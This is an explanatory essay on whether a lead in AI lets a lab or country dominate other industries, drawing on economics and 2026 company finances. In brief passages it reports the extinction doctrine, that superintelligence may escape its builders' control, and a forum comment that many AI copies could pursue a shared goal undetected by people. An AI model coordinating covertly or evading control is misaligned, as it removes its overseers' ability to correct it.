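# Does winning the AI race mean winning every other race? AI leadership, dominance of other industries, and safety

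## What does it mean to say that whoever wins AI wins everything else?

The AI race is the competition among companies and states to build the most capable artificial intelligence. The leading companies are the frontier labs, which train the most capable general AI models of their time; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. The main states are the United States and China. Many of the people who build, fund and govern AI believe that whoever leads in AI can use that lead to win in science, business, finance and war. If they are right, the winner gains almost everything. Almost any sacrifice then seems justified, and safety work that takes time seems to risk losing the race.

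### Where the claim comes from

The best-known early version of this claim is mild. In 2010 Demis Hassabis pitched his start-up DeepMind, which Google later bought, to investors with a two-step plan to solve intelligence and then "use it to solve everything else". In his explanation at Stanford, reported in McDowell (2026), solving intelligence meant building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as people, and "everything else" meant the big open questions in science and medicine. Hassabis told Fortune that DeepMind set out to be the first company to build AGI, but the plan could succeed without anyone else losing. For example, DeepMind built AlphaFold, a system that predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins, and put about 200 million predicted structures online for free. Hassabis says that three million researchers in 190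 countries use the system.

Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist and co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, gave a darker version of the motto in November 2025. In *We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes. We Need To Start Protesting!*, an interview on the podcast The Diary Of A CEO, he said that the people now spending trillions on AI think the race is winner-take-all, and that their real plan is to "first dominate intelligence and use that to dominate everything else". Harris is a critic who wants the public to push back against the race. This is his account of what lab leaders believe, and he does not attribute it to any of them by name.

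The spoken evidence for Harris's account is hearsay. He says that he talks to people at the very top of the labs, and the host, Steven Bartlett, had heard similar things, though usually "one step removed", from friends who had met the executives. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects some better, written evidence. It cites an Anthropic pitch deck, reported by the news site TechCrunch, in which the company predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". It also cites an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on how a temporary lead could become a durable one. Both passages concern how long a lead in AI might last, and neither describes a plan to dominate every other industry, so they support only part of what Harris reports.

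Donald Trump put the claim more bluntly in September 2026, when he wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in a social media post reproduced in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump on AI*. He added that the United States was leading China and everyone else, and that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Bolt (2026), in *President Trump Isn't Buying the AI Doomsday Talk*, read the guardrail remark as a rejection of warnings about AI catastrophe. Trump seemed to treat the claim as a reason to refuse other controls, but he did not explain how winning in AI would lead to winning anything else.

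On 1 September 2017, Russian president Vladimir Putin told students that the leader in AI will be "the ruler of the world", according to AP's report from Moscow, *Putin* (2017). *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (Meyer, 2017) quotes almost identical words from the state-funded broadcaster RT, so the wording is not much in doubt. He was speaking in a televised school lesson, for which the Kremlin expected more than a million viewers, according to GantNews. People who quote the remark as a declaration of intent tend to leave out the rest of it, in which Putin said that a monopoly in AI would be "strongly undesirable" and promised that if Russia came to lead, it would share the technology, as he said it did with nuclear technology.

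### Why AI and not rocketry

Harris argues that AI should be treated differently from other technologies. A discovery about rockets doesn't advance medicine, energy or software. But people make every advance in every field by thinking, so whoever automates thinking speeds up all fields at once. His examples are a better military planner, a business strategist that finds the weak points in competitors' supply chains, a trader that beats the other trading systems, and a hacker more skilled than every defender.

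Part of this claim is common ground. Economists call a technology that people use and improve across many industries, such as electricity, a general-purpose technology, and Hassabis says that AI may be *the* general-purpose technology. That alone doesn't make anyone dominant, since electricity ended up in everyone's factories. Harris's cases lead to dominance because each starts with a large jump that rivals lack. His trader gets rich by being better than all the other trading systems, and it would have no edge if every bank had the same one. So AI's generality explains how many industries a lead could affect, but someone still has to gain that lead and keep it.

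The argument also assumes that every field is held back by a shortage of thinking. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take the prospect of very fast progress seriously, but they report the sceptics' reply that even the most brilliant idea must go through procurement and production before it can be put into practice. AlphaFold offers evidence for both sides. It predicted in seconds the structure of a protein that would once have taken a laboratory years to work out. But to do this it needed to learn from about 150,000 known structures, which, as Hassabis explains in Hassabis and Manyika (2026), *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, biologists had worked out over three or four decades with very expensive equipment.

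### Who is racing, and towards what

The slogan fits two races, which makes them easy to confuse. Hassabis describes a "double race" in which companies compete with each other, in what he describes as close to a life-or-death contest for them, while the United States and China also compete. Harris takes a company's point of view when he imagines somebody owning the world economy, whereas Trump's "we" refers to a country. The two races can have different outcomes. One American lab may overtake another without changing the balance between the United States and China, and a country may lead while competition among its companies erodes their profits.

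Company leaders argue in terms of the national race. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, on the importance of actions that speed up American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals". They also note that in 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. Yet they judge that China does not so far appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive work. If they are right, the race between states is at present partly an American claim about China, though acting on that claim can start a real race.

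It is unclear who is in the AI race, and also where the race ends. Most writers say it ends at AGI, but they define AGI differently. Rendall and colleagues define it as AI that would match the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks. Hassabis requires it to have every cognitive capability of the human mind. One test he proposes is to train a system on what people knew in 1910 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Rendall and colleagues note that a few writers think AGI is already here. By those writers' definition, the claim that the first to reach AGI wins everything looks false, since nobody has won everything, but it remains untested by Hassabis's definition.

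Some people think AGI matters mainly because it could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. As Aza Raskin, who founded the Center for Humane Technology with Harris, says in *The race no one can win*, an episode of the podcast Masters of Scale, "Nukes don't make better nukes, but AI does make better AI." In theory, whoever automates AI research first would see a small lead keep growing. Raskin thinks the labs concentrate on programming for this reason, since a system that can write software is most of the way to being able to do AI research. Like Harris, he is describing the reasoning of people he opposes.

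### Five links

The slogan packs together five statements, and each of them can fail.

1. A lead in AI carries over to other industries. This fails wherever the scarce thing is something that AI does not supply, such as a factory, a permit, or patients for a clinical trial.
2. The lead lasts. This fails if rivals catch up before the leader has had time to use it.
3. The leader keeps the gains. AI could transform medicine and banking while most of the benefit went to the hospitals, banks and customers that bought it. A developer can also give its advantage away by releasing an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, so that anyone with the hardware can run it.
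4. The prize therefore justifies almost any cost. A real prize can fail this test too, if the costs include a war or a disaster that the winner would share.
5. Safety therefore gives way. A competitor may badly want to win and still take care, because the law or its customers insist on it, or because it expects a system it cannot control to be useless to it.

Whether a lead in AI carries over to other industries, whether it lasts, and whether the leader keeps the gains are questions about technology and markets that evidence can in principle settle. The slogan is true only if all three answers are yes, so it is less likely than any one of them. For illustration, suppose someone gives carry-over an 80% chance, durability an 80% chance if the lead carries over, and the leader keeping the gains an 80% chance if both hold. They should then give the slogan about a 51% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).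 People who state the slogan confidently rarely make this adjustment.

How much a prize justifies depends partly on values and on how much risk one accepts, but whether people will sacrifice safety for it depends on what they believe. A lab or government that wrongly believed that winning AI meant winning everything else would spend as much and cut as many corners as it would if the belief were true. Rendall and colleagues make this point about states, arguing that the mere possibility that the first country to reach superintelligence could take over the world may be enough to start an arms race, in which each side's precautions alarm the other. So refuting the claim about the prize would not remove the danger unless people also believed the refutation.

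### Three doctrines

Amadori and colleagues sorted what experts have said about AGI and superintelligence into three doctrines. The doctrines differ largely in which of the five links their holders accept, although Amadori and colleagues do not use the links themselves.

Holders of the dominance doctrine believe that a lead in AI carries over to other fields, lasts, and benefits whoever holds it. Their reasoning starts from recursive self-improvement. Once AI does most AI research, human researchers no longer limit the pace, and AI may ease even shortages of computing power and energy by designing better chips. A small gap then widens until nobody can close it. The leader uses its superior AI to develop new weapons and rapidly expand industrial production, which gives it a decisive strategic advantage, Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. It could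 then shut down every other AI programme by threat or by force. Amadori and colleagues base their account of the doctrine mainly on a few writers, including Amodei, Dan Hendrycks and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose essay series *Situational Awareness* appeared in 2024.

These writers treat staying ahead as an imperative, even though they are not sure that their side would win. Their views on safety vary more than the slogan suggests. Aschenbrenner, for example, wants the United States to secure a decisive lead and then offer China a deal that includes safety rules, which leaves much of the safety until after the victory. The whole doctrine also rests on the assumption that whoever builds superintelligence will be able to control it.

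Holders of the extinction doctrine accept most of this argument but deny that the leader would keep the gains. They also expect fast progress and enormous power, but they think superintelligence will arrive before the methods for controlling it, so the gains will go to the AI rather than to the company or country that built it. In their view, winning is therefore worth no sacrifice, and a race that squeezes out safety work brings on the outcome they fear.

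Nearly everyone else holds the replacement doctrine. They expect AI to take over some or most human tasks and do them faster and more cheaply, so they accept that it will affect many industries. They deny that it will produce a military technology with which one actor could prevail over all the others. Some of them do worry about extreme concentrations of wealth and power, in which a few owners might keep a large share of the gains. For this group, the gains from winning may be very large, but they are of a kind that earlier technologies also offered, and they do not justify doing whatever it takes to win.

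Amadori and colleagues campaign for limits on superintelligence, which is relevant to how they sort views about AI. They distinguish carefully between dominance and extinction, where the dispute over control matters most to their cause, but they group together everyone who expects anything from partial automation to an economy with almost no human workers. They concede that the categories overlap and that many experts hedge. They also write about the first "actor" without separating the race between companies from the race between states. Hassabis is hard to place in these categories. He expects AGI within a few years, with ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, which is more upheaval than most of the replacement camp allows for. He also thinks it would be wrong for only a few companies or nations to benefit.

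## How could a lead in AI become a lead in other industries?

An AI company can profit from another industry by selling its model to the firms already there or by using the model to compete with them. Selling could make the company very rich while existing banks and drug makers continued to lead their industries. To lead those industries itself, the company would have to enter them and win, or gain a great deal of control over the firms that buy its model.

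### Replacing paid staff with copies of a model

The most direct route is through paid work. When Harris spoke on The Diary Of A CEO of owning the world economy, he had in mind AI that is better than people at all paid work. An employer would choose between a system that works around the clock at superhuman speed and a person who sleeps, falls ill, needs health insurance and might report wrongdoing.

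Training such a system is expensive, but each extra copy needs only the computing power to run it. A law firm might spend a year recruiting and training 500 human associates. By renting more computers, it could have 500 AI associates the same day, each as good as the best one. It could then charge less, take clients from other firms and spend the revenue on more copies. In an essay excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argues that most people picture a very smart assistant for everyone and overlook the bigger advantage of AI workers, which is that a company can copy, merge and scale them.

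All of this can happen without the AI developer owning the law firm. Like Harris's trading system, the associates give no firm an edge once every firm can rent them, and newcomers may find it easier to start. The OECD, in *Artificial intelligence and competitive dynamics in downstream markets*, describes how AI may lower barriers to entry by replacing labour and letting smaller firms be efficient. It also warns about access to data and restrictions on models, and concludes that the effect on competition depends heavily on context. The developer becomes dominant by this route only if it keeps the best workers for itself or charges so much for them that it takes most of the gain.

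### Faster research

A lab could also use copies of its AI as researchers. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They estimate that the total amount of thinking AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. This makes little difference while the AI total is small, but once it rivals the human total, overall research effort starts to grow at roughly the AI rate. They think this would probably fit a century of technological progress into less than ten years. A lab that kept such researchers to itself might then overtake battery makers or chemical companies with decades of experience.

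The 500-fold figure measures effort, and MacAskill and Moorhouse extrapolate it from growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms. Discoveries may not grow in proportion, because research requires more than thought. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest gains in fields that advance through reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computational biology, and smaller gains where experiments are slow or expensive, as in particle physics and drug development.

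Some simple arithmetic shows how much a bottleneck matters. Suppose, for illustration, that clinical trials take up 70% of the time needed to develop a drug and that AI cannot shorten them. If AI makes all the other work *s* times as fast, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ (0.7 + 0.3/*s*).

The factor is 1.37 when the other work is ten times as fast, and only 1.43 when it is infinitely fast. Even then, a drug that used to take ten years still takes seven. A lab with infinitely fast research would therefore finish less than four months ahead of a rival with a tenfold speedup, though that small lead might still be enough to win a patent.

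This calculation covers only the time one drug takes. AI could also pick better candidates, so that fewer trials fail, or prepare enough candidates to keep many more trials running at once. Either would produce more drugs per year without shortening any single trial. But the trials would still need patients, and the drugs would still need approval. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine. The key American meeting on its emergency authorisation took place almost a month after the companies announced their trial results, possibly in part because the regulator has to give 15 days' notice of such meetings.

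Tamay Besiroglu, who co-founded the company Mechanize to automate all work, made a broader version of this objection in an interview with Patel. He said that talking about an "intelligence explosion" is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Physical power grew dramatically, but much else had to change with it.

### Why inventors often miss out on the profit

The standard theory of general-purpose technologies gives reasons to expect both wide effects and shared gains. *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992; final version 1995) stressed that these technologies not only spread and improve but also make their users' own innovation more productive. For example, a better computer chip lets a hearing-aid company design a better hearing aid, and hearing-aid sales help pay for the next chip.

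The chip maker and the hearing-aid company therefore depend on each other's investments, and neither collects the full benefit of its own. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg concluded that both sides tend to invest too little. Something similar could happen with AI. A hospital gets limited use from a model until it reorganises its records and retrains its staff, at its own expense. If the managers expect the AI company to raise its prices afterwards, or to open clinics of its own, they have a reason to invest less. An AI company that announces plans to take over its customers' industries may therefore slow the adoption it depends on.

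*Profiting from technological innovation* (Teece, 1986) explains why the firm that makes an invention can get a very small share of the gains, often less than customers and imitators get. It argues that the firm's share depends on how easy the invention is to copy and on who owns the complementary assets, meaning the other things needed to profit from it, such as factories, distribution or after-sales service.

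His best example is the CAT scanner, which combines X-ray images into cross-sections of the body. Teece tells the story in a later version of the paper, *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*. The British company EMI introduced the scanner in the United States in 1973, but it could not provide the extensive training and support that hospitals needed to use the machine. General Electric and a company called Technicare already sold medical equipment and had good reputations for service, and they could take the scanner apart and copy its main features. EMI had lost its lead by 1978. In 1979 its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention, and the collapse of the scanner business forced EMI to sell itself to a rescuer. New rules on hospital spending had also shrunk the market, so EMI's lack of complementary assets was only part of the reason it failed.

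Teece distinguished assets that anyone can buy from those tailored to a particular use. An inventor can rent ordinary factory space from many suppliers, but it has much less bargaining power if it needs the only suitable distribution network. If the invention is easy to copy and another firm completely controls a specialised asset, that firm could conceivably take all the profit. If the invention is hard to copy, the inventor can license it or take its time building the assets it lacks.

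AI fits both descriptions. Customers who use a model over the internet see its answers but not its parameters, so they cannot simply copy the model. But keeping the parameters secret does not stop a rival lab from training an equally good model of its own. AI could also supply some of the assets that EMI lacked. A company with AGI might provide round-the-clock training and technical advice to every hospital in the country. It would still need people to repair the machines, permission to sell them and hospitals willing to buy them, so Teece's argument should apply more to physical and legal assets than to expertise.

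### Selling the model or entering the market

Suppose an industry spends $100bn a year and a new AI model would cut its costs to $60bn. If the model has no rival, its owner can charge the industry at most $40bn a year, because at any higher price the firms would be better off without it.

Now suppose that another company has a model that cuts costs by 35%, to $65bn. If competition drives the price of this model down to the cost of running it, which for simplicity we can treat as zero, the owner of the better model can charge only about $5bn. The rest of the saving goes to the industry's firms, or to their customers if the firms compete on price. In general, the most the leader can charge is

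the industry's costs × (the leader's saving − the best rival's saving) + the price of the rival's model.

The leader has the best model in both cases, but the most it can charge falls from $40bn to $5bn. The size of its lead therefore matters much more than simply being ahead. A free open-weight model that cut costs by 35% would have the same effect as a commercial one. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) describes fierce competition among the leading developers of large language models, which makes the lower figure more realistic for that market. Two developers that avoided undercutting each other could both charge more.

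Even a monopolist might get less than $40bn. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models an economy that buys its AI from a single foreign supplier. Workers displaced by AI look for jobs elsewhere, which pushes down wages and makes people a cheaper alternative to AI. In the example above, suppose that the whole $40bn saving comes from replacing staff, and that those staff would now accept a quarter less pay. Firms could rehire them for $30bn, so they would pay at most $30bn for the AI.

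The owner could not escape these limits by entering the industry itself, because it would earn no more than it could by selling the model. With no rival model, it could produce everything for $60bn and sell it for just under $100bn, which is what it costs the existing firms to produce. It would make almost $40bn, the same as from selling the model, but it would first have to pay for the factories, licences and sales force. If its competitors could use the 35% model, they could produce for $65bn, and the owner would make no more than $5bn.

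Economists and lawyers of the Chicago School used this reasoning, known as the "single monopoly profit" argument, to defend companies accused of extending a monopoly from one market to another. They held that there is only one monopoly profit, and that a monopolist can collect it through the price of its original product. The monopolist also benefits when its customers are efficient and compete with each other, because cheaper and better final products raise demand for what it sells. By this reasoning, a dominant AI company would want thriving drug companies as customers and would have no particular reason to become a drug company itself.

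Athey and Scott Morton show how an AI monopolist could take much of an industry's gain by charging a fee for each use and a fixed fee for access. The usage fee raises customers' costs and therefore their prices, while the access fee reduces the number of firms that can afford to start up. In their model, a monopolist generally charges both, and if a government caps one, the monopolist collects more through the other. A country that imports its AI could end up poorer overall, because the fees go abroad while its displaced workers earn less. The country that supplies the AI could gain a great deal from the importer's industries without owning any of them. The model is theoretical and assumes a single supplier, and competition would reduce the fees.

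### When entering does pay

The single monopoly profit argument assumes that a monopolist can charge each customer what the product is worth to that customer. *Tying, Bundled Discounts, and the Death of the Single Monopoly Profit Theory* (Elhauge, 2009) argues that it usually cannot, and that it can often raise its profits by tying a second product to the first. Suppose a hospital would pay $8m for an AI model and $2m for record-keeping software, while a bank would pay $2m for the model and $8m for the software. If an AI company sells the two products separately, the best single price for each is $8m, and it brings in $16m. If it sells them only as a bundle for $10m, it brings in $20m. The AI company therefore has a reason to make record-keeping software, even if other companies make it just as well.

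Riordan (2005) reviewed research on companies that own several stages of production and discussed another exception, which economists call restoring monopoly power. A drug company might pay a great deal to be the only one with a powerful model. But once it has paid, the AI company is tempted to sell the model to that company's rivals too. Drug companies that foresee this will offer less. If the AI company makes the drugs itself, it doesn't need to convince a buyer that the model will stay exclusive.

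Price controls can have a similar effect. When American regulators limited what the Bell telephone monopoly could charge for basic service, the company could gain by favouring its own equipment and long-distance calls over competitors'. A government that capped the price of AI but not of products made with it might push AI companies into other industries in the same way.

An AI company may also enter a market to defend its main business. A firm that builds a popular coding tool on the company's model gains users, revenue and data, which it might later use to train a competing model. The company may also enter because its customers are slow to make good use of its model. If hospitals save only 10% with a model that could save them 40%, they will pay no more than that 10% for it, and a new clinic designed around the model could do much better.

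A lab's entry into another industry doesn't by itself show that it is trying to dominate that industry, because entry can be profitable without excluding competitors. When an AI company and a drug company each add their own profit margin, the drug can cost more than the price that would maximize their combined profit. A single company that did both could charge less, sell more and still earn more than the two did separately. Riordan's review also covers this effect, which it calls eliminating markups.

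### Keeping the best model, learning from customers and cutting off rivals

A lab could sell its second-best model and keep the best one for its own use. It would earn money from customers while always having better tools than they did. In the example above, it might sell them a model that cuts costs by 35% and use the one that cuts costs by 40% in its own business.

Withholding its best model to compete in other industries would be less profitable for a lab than it sounds. The lab would give up whatever customers would have paid for the model, and it may not earn that back by entering their industry. Keeping a model secret makes more sense when selling it would destroy much of its value, as with a trading system, or a model good at AI research, which a rival could use to catch up. Competitors can also train their own models on a public model's answers, which is another reason to hold the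 best one back. But a lab that hides its best work may find it harder to attract users and investors.

A lab can learn about other industries from its customers. When thousands of insurers and law firms use its model, the lab can see which tasks they give it, where the model fails and how much they will spend. It could use what it learns to improve the model at insurance work, and then sell insurance software or insurance itself. Business customers can insist on contracts that forbid training on their data, but the lab would still know from its invoices which industries find AI most valuable.

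Economists disagree about how much this information is worth. Athey and Scott Morton list proprietary data on how people use AI as one of the barriers that could leave a market with only one or a few suppliers. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, concludes in *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* that existing research gives limited support to fears of lasting monopolies or "data moats". It notes that firms can already get many AI inputs through contracts and open-source components. That evidence comes from markets where customers can choose between models, so it is a weaker guide to what would happen if one lab were far ahead.

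A lab could also refuse to serve a competitor, delay its access to new models or charge it more. Teece describes something similar in the petrochemical industry. Companies that license a chemical process often depend on its inventor for the catalyst, which they cannot reproduce even by analysing it. If they break the contract, the inventor can stop supplying the catalyst, which may force their plant to close.

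How much damage an AI company could do in this way depends on the alternatives. In the example, a firm that lost the 40% model and had no substitute would see its costs for the same output rise from $60 back to $100, leaving out any fee for the model. If it could switch to the 35% model, its costs would rise only to $65. That increase of about 8% could still ruin a supermarket, but probably not a drug company with a patent. Athey and Scott Morton see a further danger when the company that supplies AI also controls how products reach users, as the owner of a mobile operating system does. Such a company could shut out a competitor even if the competitor had a good model of its own.

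### Trading and investing on better forecasts

Trading in financial markets seems to avoid all these obstacles, since it requires no factory or clinical trial. A lab whose AI predicted prices better than anyone else's could trade on those predictions and reinvest the profits. Small leads can also matter more in trading. A system that is right a moment before the others may take nearly all the profit from a trade, whereas a slightly better cost-cutting model earns only slightly more.

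But the profit is limited. Buying a lot of a share pushes up its price, so the trader's own orders reduce the profit left to make. Other traders notice the pattern and copy it, or refuse to trade with someone who always seems to know more than they do. Some events are hard to predict even for a clever forecaster, because the necessary information does not exist yet or someone else has it. A better forecaster could become enormously rich without being able to "consolidate all the wealth", as Harris put it on The Diary Of A CEO.

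A lab also knows what its next model can do, while other investors do not. Teece noted that an inventor can buy complementary assets cheaply before announcing an invention. A lab that expected its model to produce thousands of promising drugs could buy companies that run clinical trials. The shortage of trials that slowed the lab's research would then make those companies more valuable. The lab would need a lot of money, and it would have to buy before other investors also expected AI to make trials scarce and bid up the companies' prices.

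### Winning by ordinary competition

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) expects automated firms to beat their competitors "in normal capitalist ways, rather than a single AI outthinking everyone else". He argues that powerful people are powerful mostly because many others trust them or accept their authority, and that the cleverest scientists do not run the world. His example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, even though Britain's large supply of people like him helped it build an empire.

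A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post thought AI systems could do more together than the post suggested. People have to divide planning, technical knowledge and social skill among many individuals, but thousands of nearly identical AI copies could combine all three and might pursue a shared goal in ways that people could not prevent or even detect. This is a serious objection if the systems have goals of their own. It is less clear that such coordination would help a company sell cars, because the copies would still need factories, suppliers and buyers.

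If Patel is right, an AI company would take over an industry the way successful companies usually do, by offering something cheaper or better and reinvesting the profits. Competitors and regulators would be able to see it happening, but they might not have long to respond, since a firm that can copy its workers can expand much faster than one that has to train them.

Competing in other industries does not seem to be the AI labs' main focus. In GZERO Media's *The risks of reckless AI rollout with Tristan Harris*, Harris says that they put "most of their investment dollars" into the next model instead of applying the one they have, though he gives no figures. He says an impressive model attracts users, who help attract investors. The investors' money pays for chips and researchers, and the users' activity provides training data for the next model. A lab that concentrated on improving factories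 would fall behind in this cycle and find it harder to raise money. China's main aim, by contrast, is to use AI in manufacturing and medicine, according to Harris.

His interviewer, Ian Bremmer, was surprised that more companies did not go after the money in industrial uses. Harris answered that the labs believe a more intelligent model will solve all these other problems later. That is a reasonable bet in industries limited by intelligence. In other industries, a company that starts building factories or running clinical trials now could still be ahead when the better model arrives.

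## Are AI companies taking over other industries now?

As of December 2026, AI companies mostly supply other industries. The main exception is software, where the labs sell coding tools that compete with their own customers' products. OpenAI has also started selling advertising. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which had to publish its finances before selling shares to the public in November 2026. It told investors that AI tools bring in "substantially all of our revenue", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. It therefore earns almost nothing from selling its own drugs, insurance or legal advice. However, revenue is a poor guide to whether a company has recently entered an industry, since a lab that started developing a drug this year would have nothing to sell for years.

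### A supplier to most large companies

More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, according to Arizona Daily Star's *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. Anthropic mostly charges customers by how much they use its models, an approach it calls "pay-for-intelligence" in its IPO filing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*.

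For a company with billions in revenue, $100,000 may only pay for one department's experiment. But around 250 customers each spent at least $10m over the same year. Customers who were already paying Anthropic a year earlier now spend about nine times as much, based on the retention figure in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*.

Anthropic also depends on a few large customers. The five largest brought in roughly $8bn, about a quarter of its revenue, in the first nine months of 2026, and it warned investors that large customers could cut their spending or stop. If it tried to take over those customers' businesses, it would put that income at risk.

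### Revenue compared with the work AI might replace

Anthropic's revenue rose from $386m in 2024 to $4.59bn in 2025, and to $33.24bn in the first nine months of 2026. American rules require an outside audit of the annual figures in a share prospectus, but not the quarterly ones.

OpenAI is privately held, and its recent figures come from the press. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that OpenAI had revenue of $10bn in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. OpenAI declined to comment.

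Reports of OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) conflict. OpenAI told investors the figure was about $50bn at the end of September, while another report put it at $70bn, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter*. It was still about $50bn at the end of November, almost 20% below OpenAI's target, according to a Guardian report cited in NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check*.

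| Company and period | Revenue | Where the figure comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.59bn | Company filing; audit required |
| Anthropic, July to September 2026 | $16.96bn | Company filing; no audit required |
| OpenAI, July to September 2026 | about $10bn | Unnamed person, through Bloomberg |
| OpenAI, annualised, end of November 2026 | about $50bn | The Guardian, through NDTV Profit |

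The two companies also count revenue differently. Anthropic includes sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of these sales, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), a Russian news report. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is therefore probably smaller than it appears in the table.

In its prospectus, Anthropic in effect put its potential market at $40 trillion, its estimate of the value of all work by knowledge workers worldwide in 2025, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*. Four quarters like its latest would bring Anthropic about $68bn. With OpenAI's $50bn, the total would be $118bn, or about 0.3% of the $40 trillion.

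That percentage could understate how much work AI has taken over, because AI may be much cheaper than the people it replaces. If AI did every task for a tenth of what people would charge, for example, $118bn of AI revenue could represent almost $1.2 trillion of human work, or about 3% of the total. But some of the revenue comes from work that nobody would have paid a person to do, and from people using chatbots in their free time. Anthropic also had a reason to choose a large estimate, since it was trying to sell shares.

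The percentage could also change quickly. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47% in the third quarter. It is very unlikely to sustain that rate, which would bring it to $40 trillion a year in a little over four years. Its growth had already slowed from 144% in the quarter before, and OpenAI's annualised revenue barely moved between September and November.

### Coding tools

The labs first built a large business of their own in software. Anthropic sells access to its model, Claude, to companies that build products with it, and also sells finished products such as the coding tool Claude Code. OpenAI has a coding tool called Codex. Both labs compete with companies such as Cursor, which makes a code editor that offers models from several labs.

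In the third quarter of 2026, more than half of the Anthropic customers that spent at least $100,000 a year used both its platform for building products and at least one of its own applications, up from around 30% in the last quarter of 2025. Some of these customers may have replaced another company's software with Anthropic's, but they may also have added Anthropic's to what they already had.

Cursor did very well despite this competition. Its annualised revenue grew from $1bn to roughly $4bn in a year, according to the newsletter AI Central's *Access Revoked*. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, then bought it for $60bn, about 15 times its revenue. That price would make little sense if SpaceX had expected the labs' own tools to wipe Cursor out. Revenue overstates Cursor's success, since part of the money goes to the labs whose models it offers, but with growth this fast it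 is hard to say that the labs have displaced it.

Software is also where the labs can most easily replace their own staff. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026. Yet its workforce grew by about 170% over the year, to roughly 5,300 people. Revenue grew far faster, so revenue per employee rose from $1.4m to over $6.6m. Much of that revenue pays for computing power, so each person's productivity has risen by less than this figure suggests. Still, Anthropic, which has the earliest access to Claude, has so far used it to grow with fewer new staff than it would otherwise have needed.

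### OpenAI and Cursor

SpaceX bought xAI, Musk's frontier AI lab, in February 2026 and completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August. By then, Cursor was already offering Grok 4.5, a model built with SpaceX's AI division, according to *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (Constantin, 2026).

On 28 August OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, proposing 12 November as the date. It said Cursor would also get none of its future models, including Astra, which it was about to release. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says the company could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. According to OpenAI, Twitter broke a contract with it after Musk bought Twitter, and Musk admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. Musk had acknowledged in court that xAI used OpenAI's models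 to generate training data, which he called standard practice in the industry.

OpenAI cited trust as its reason, but the decision also had an obvious competitive benefit. If OpenAI had kept supplying Cursor, it would have given the owner of a rival lab access to its best models, and that lab might have used their answers to train its own. OpenAI's concern about broken contracts is hard to separate from its concern about helping a competitor, because the alleged violation was itself a way of catching up with OpenAI.

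Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure for our business". He also said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Developers could keep using OpenAI's models in Cursor through their own OpenAI accounts or through cloud services such as Microsoft Azure. The same day, Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor. Because of these alternatives, OpenAI's decision could inconvenience Cursor but was unlikely to ruin it.

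Anthropic had made similar decisions a year earlier. In June 2025 it restricted Claude access for Windsurf, another coding tool, amid reports that OpenAI might buy the company. Two months later it cut off OpenAI's access after finding that OpenAI's staff had used Claude for internal comparisons before a major launch. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using its models to build competing AI.

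In all of these cases a lab was trying to keep its model away from a rival lab. None involved a lab cutting off a bank or a drug company to take its customers. But they give other businesses a reason to worry. After nearly four years of working with OpenAI, Cursor lost access to its models because of who had bought Cursor. A company that depended on one lab for most of its work would have been in much more trouble.

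### Buying a way in

SpaceX paid for Cursor entirely in its own shares, which increased its share count by only about 3%. A company whose shares are expensive enough can buy its way into another industry without first outcompeting the companies in it. The belief that AI will win everything can therefore be partly self-fulfilling. Investors who hold it bid up the shares of AI companies, which can then use those shares to buy businesses in other industries.

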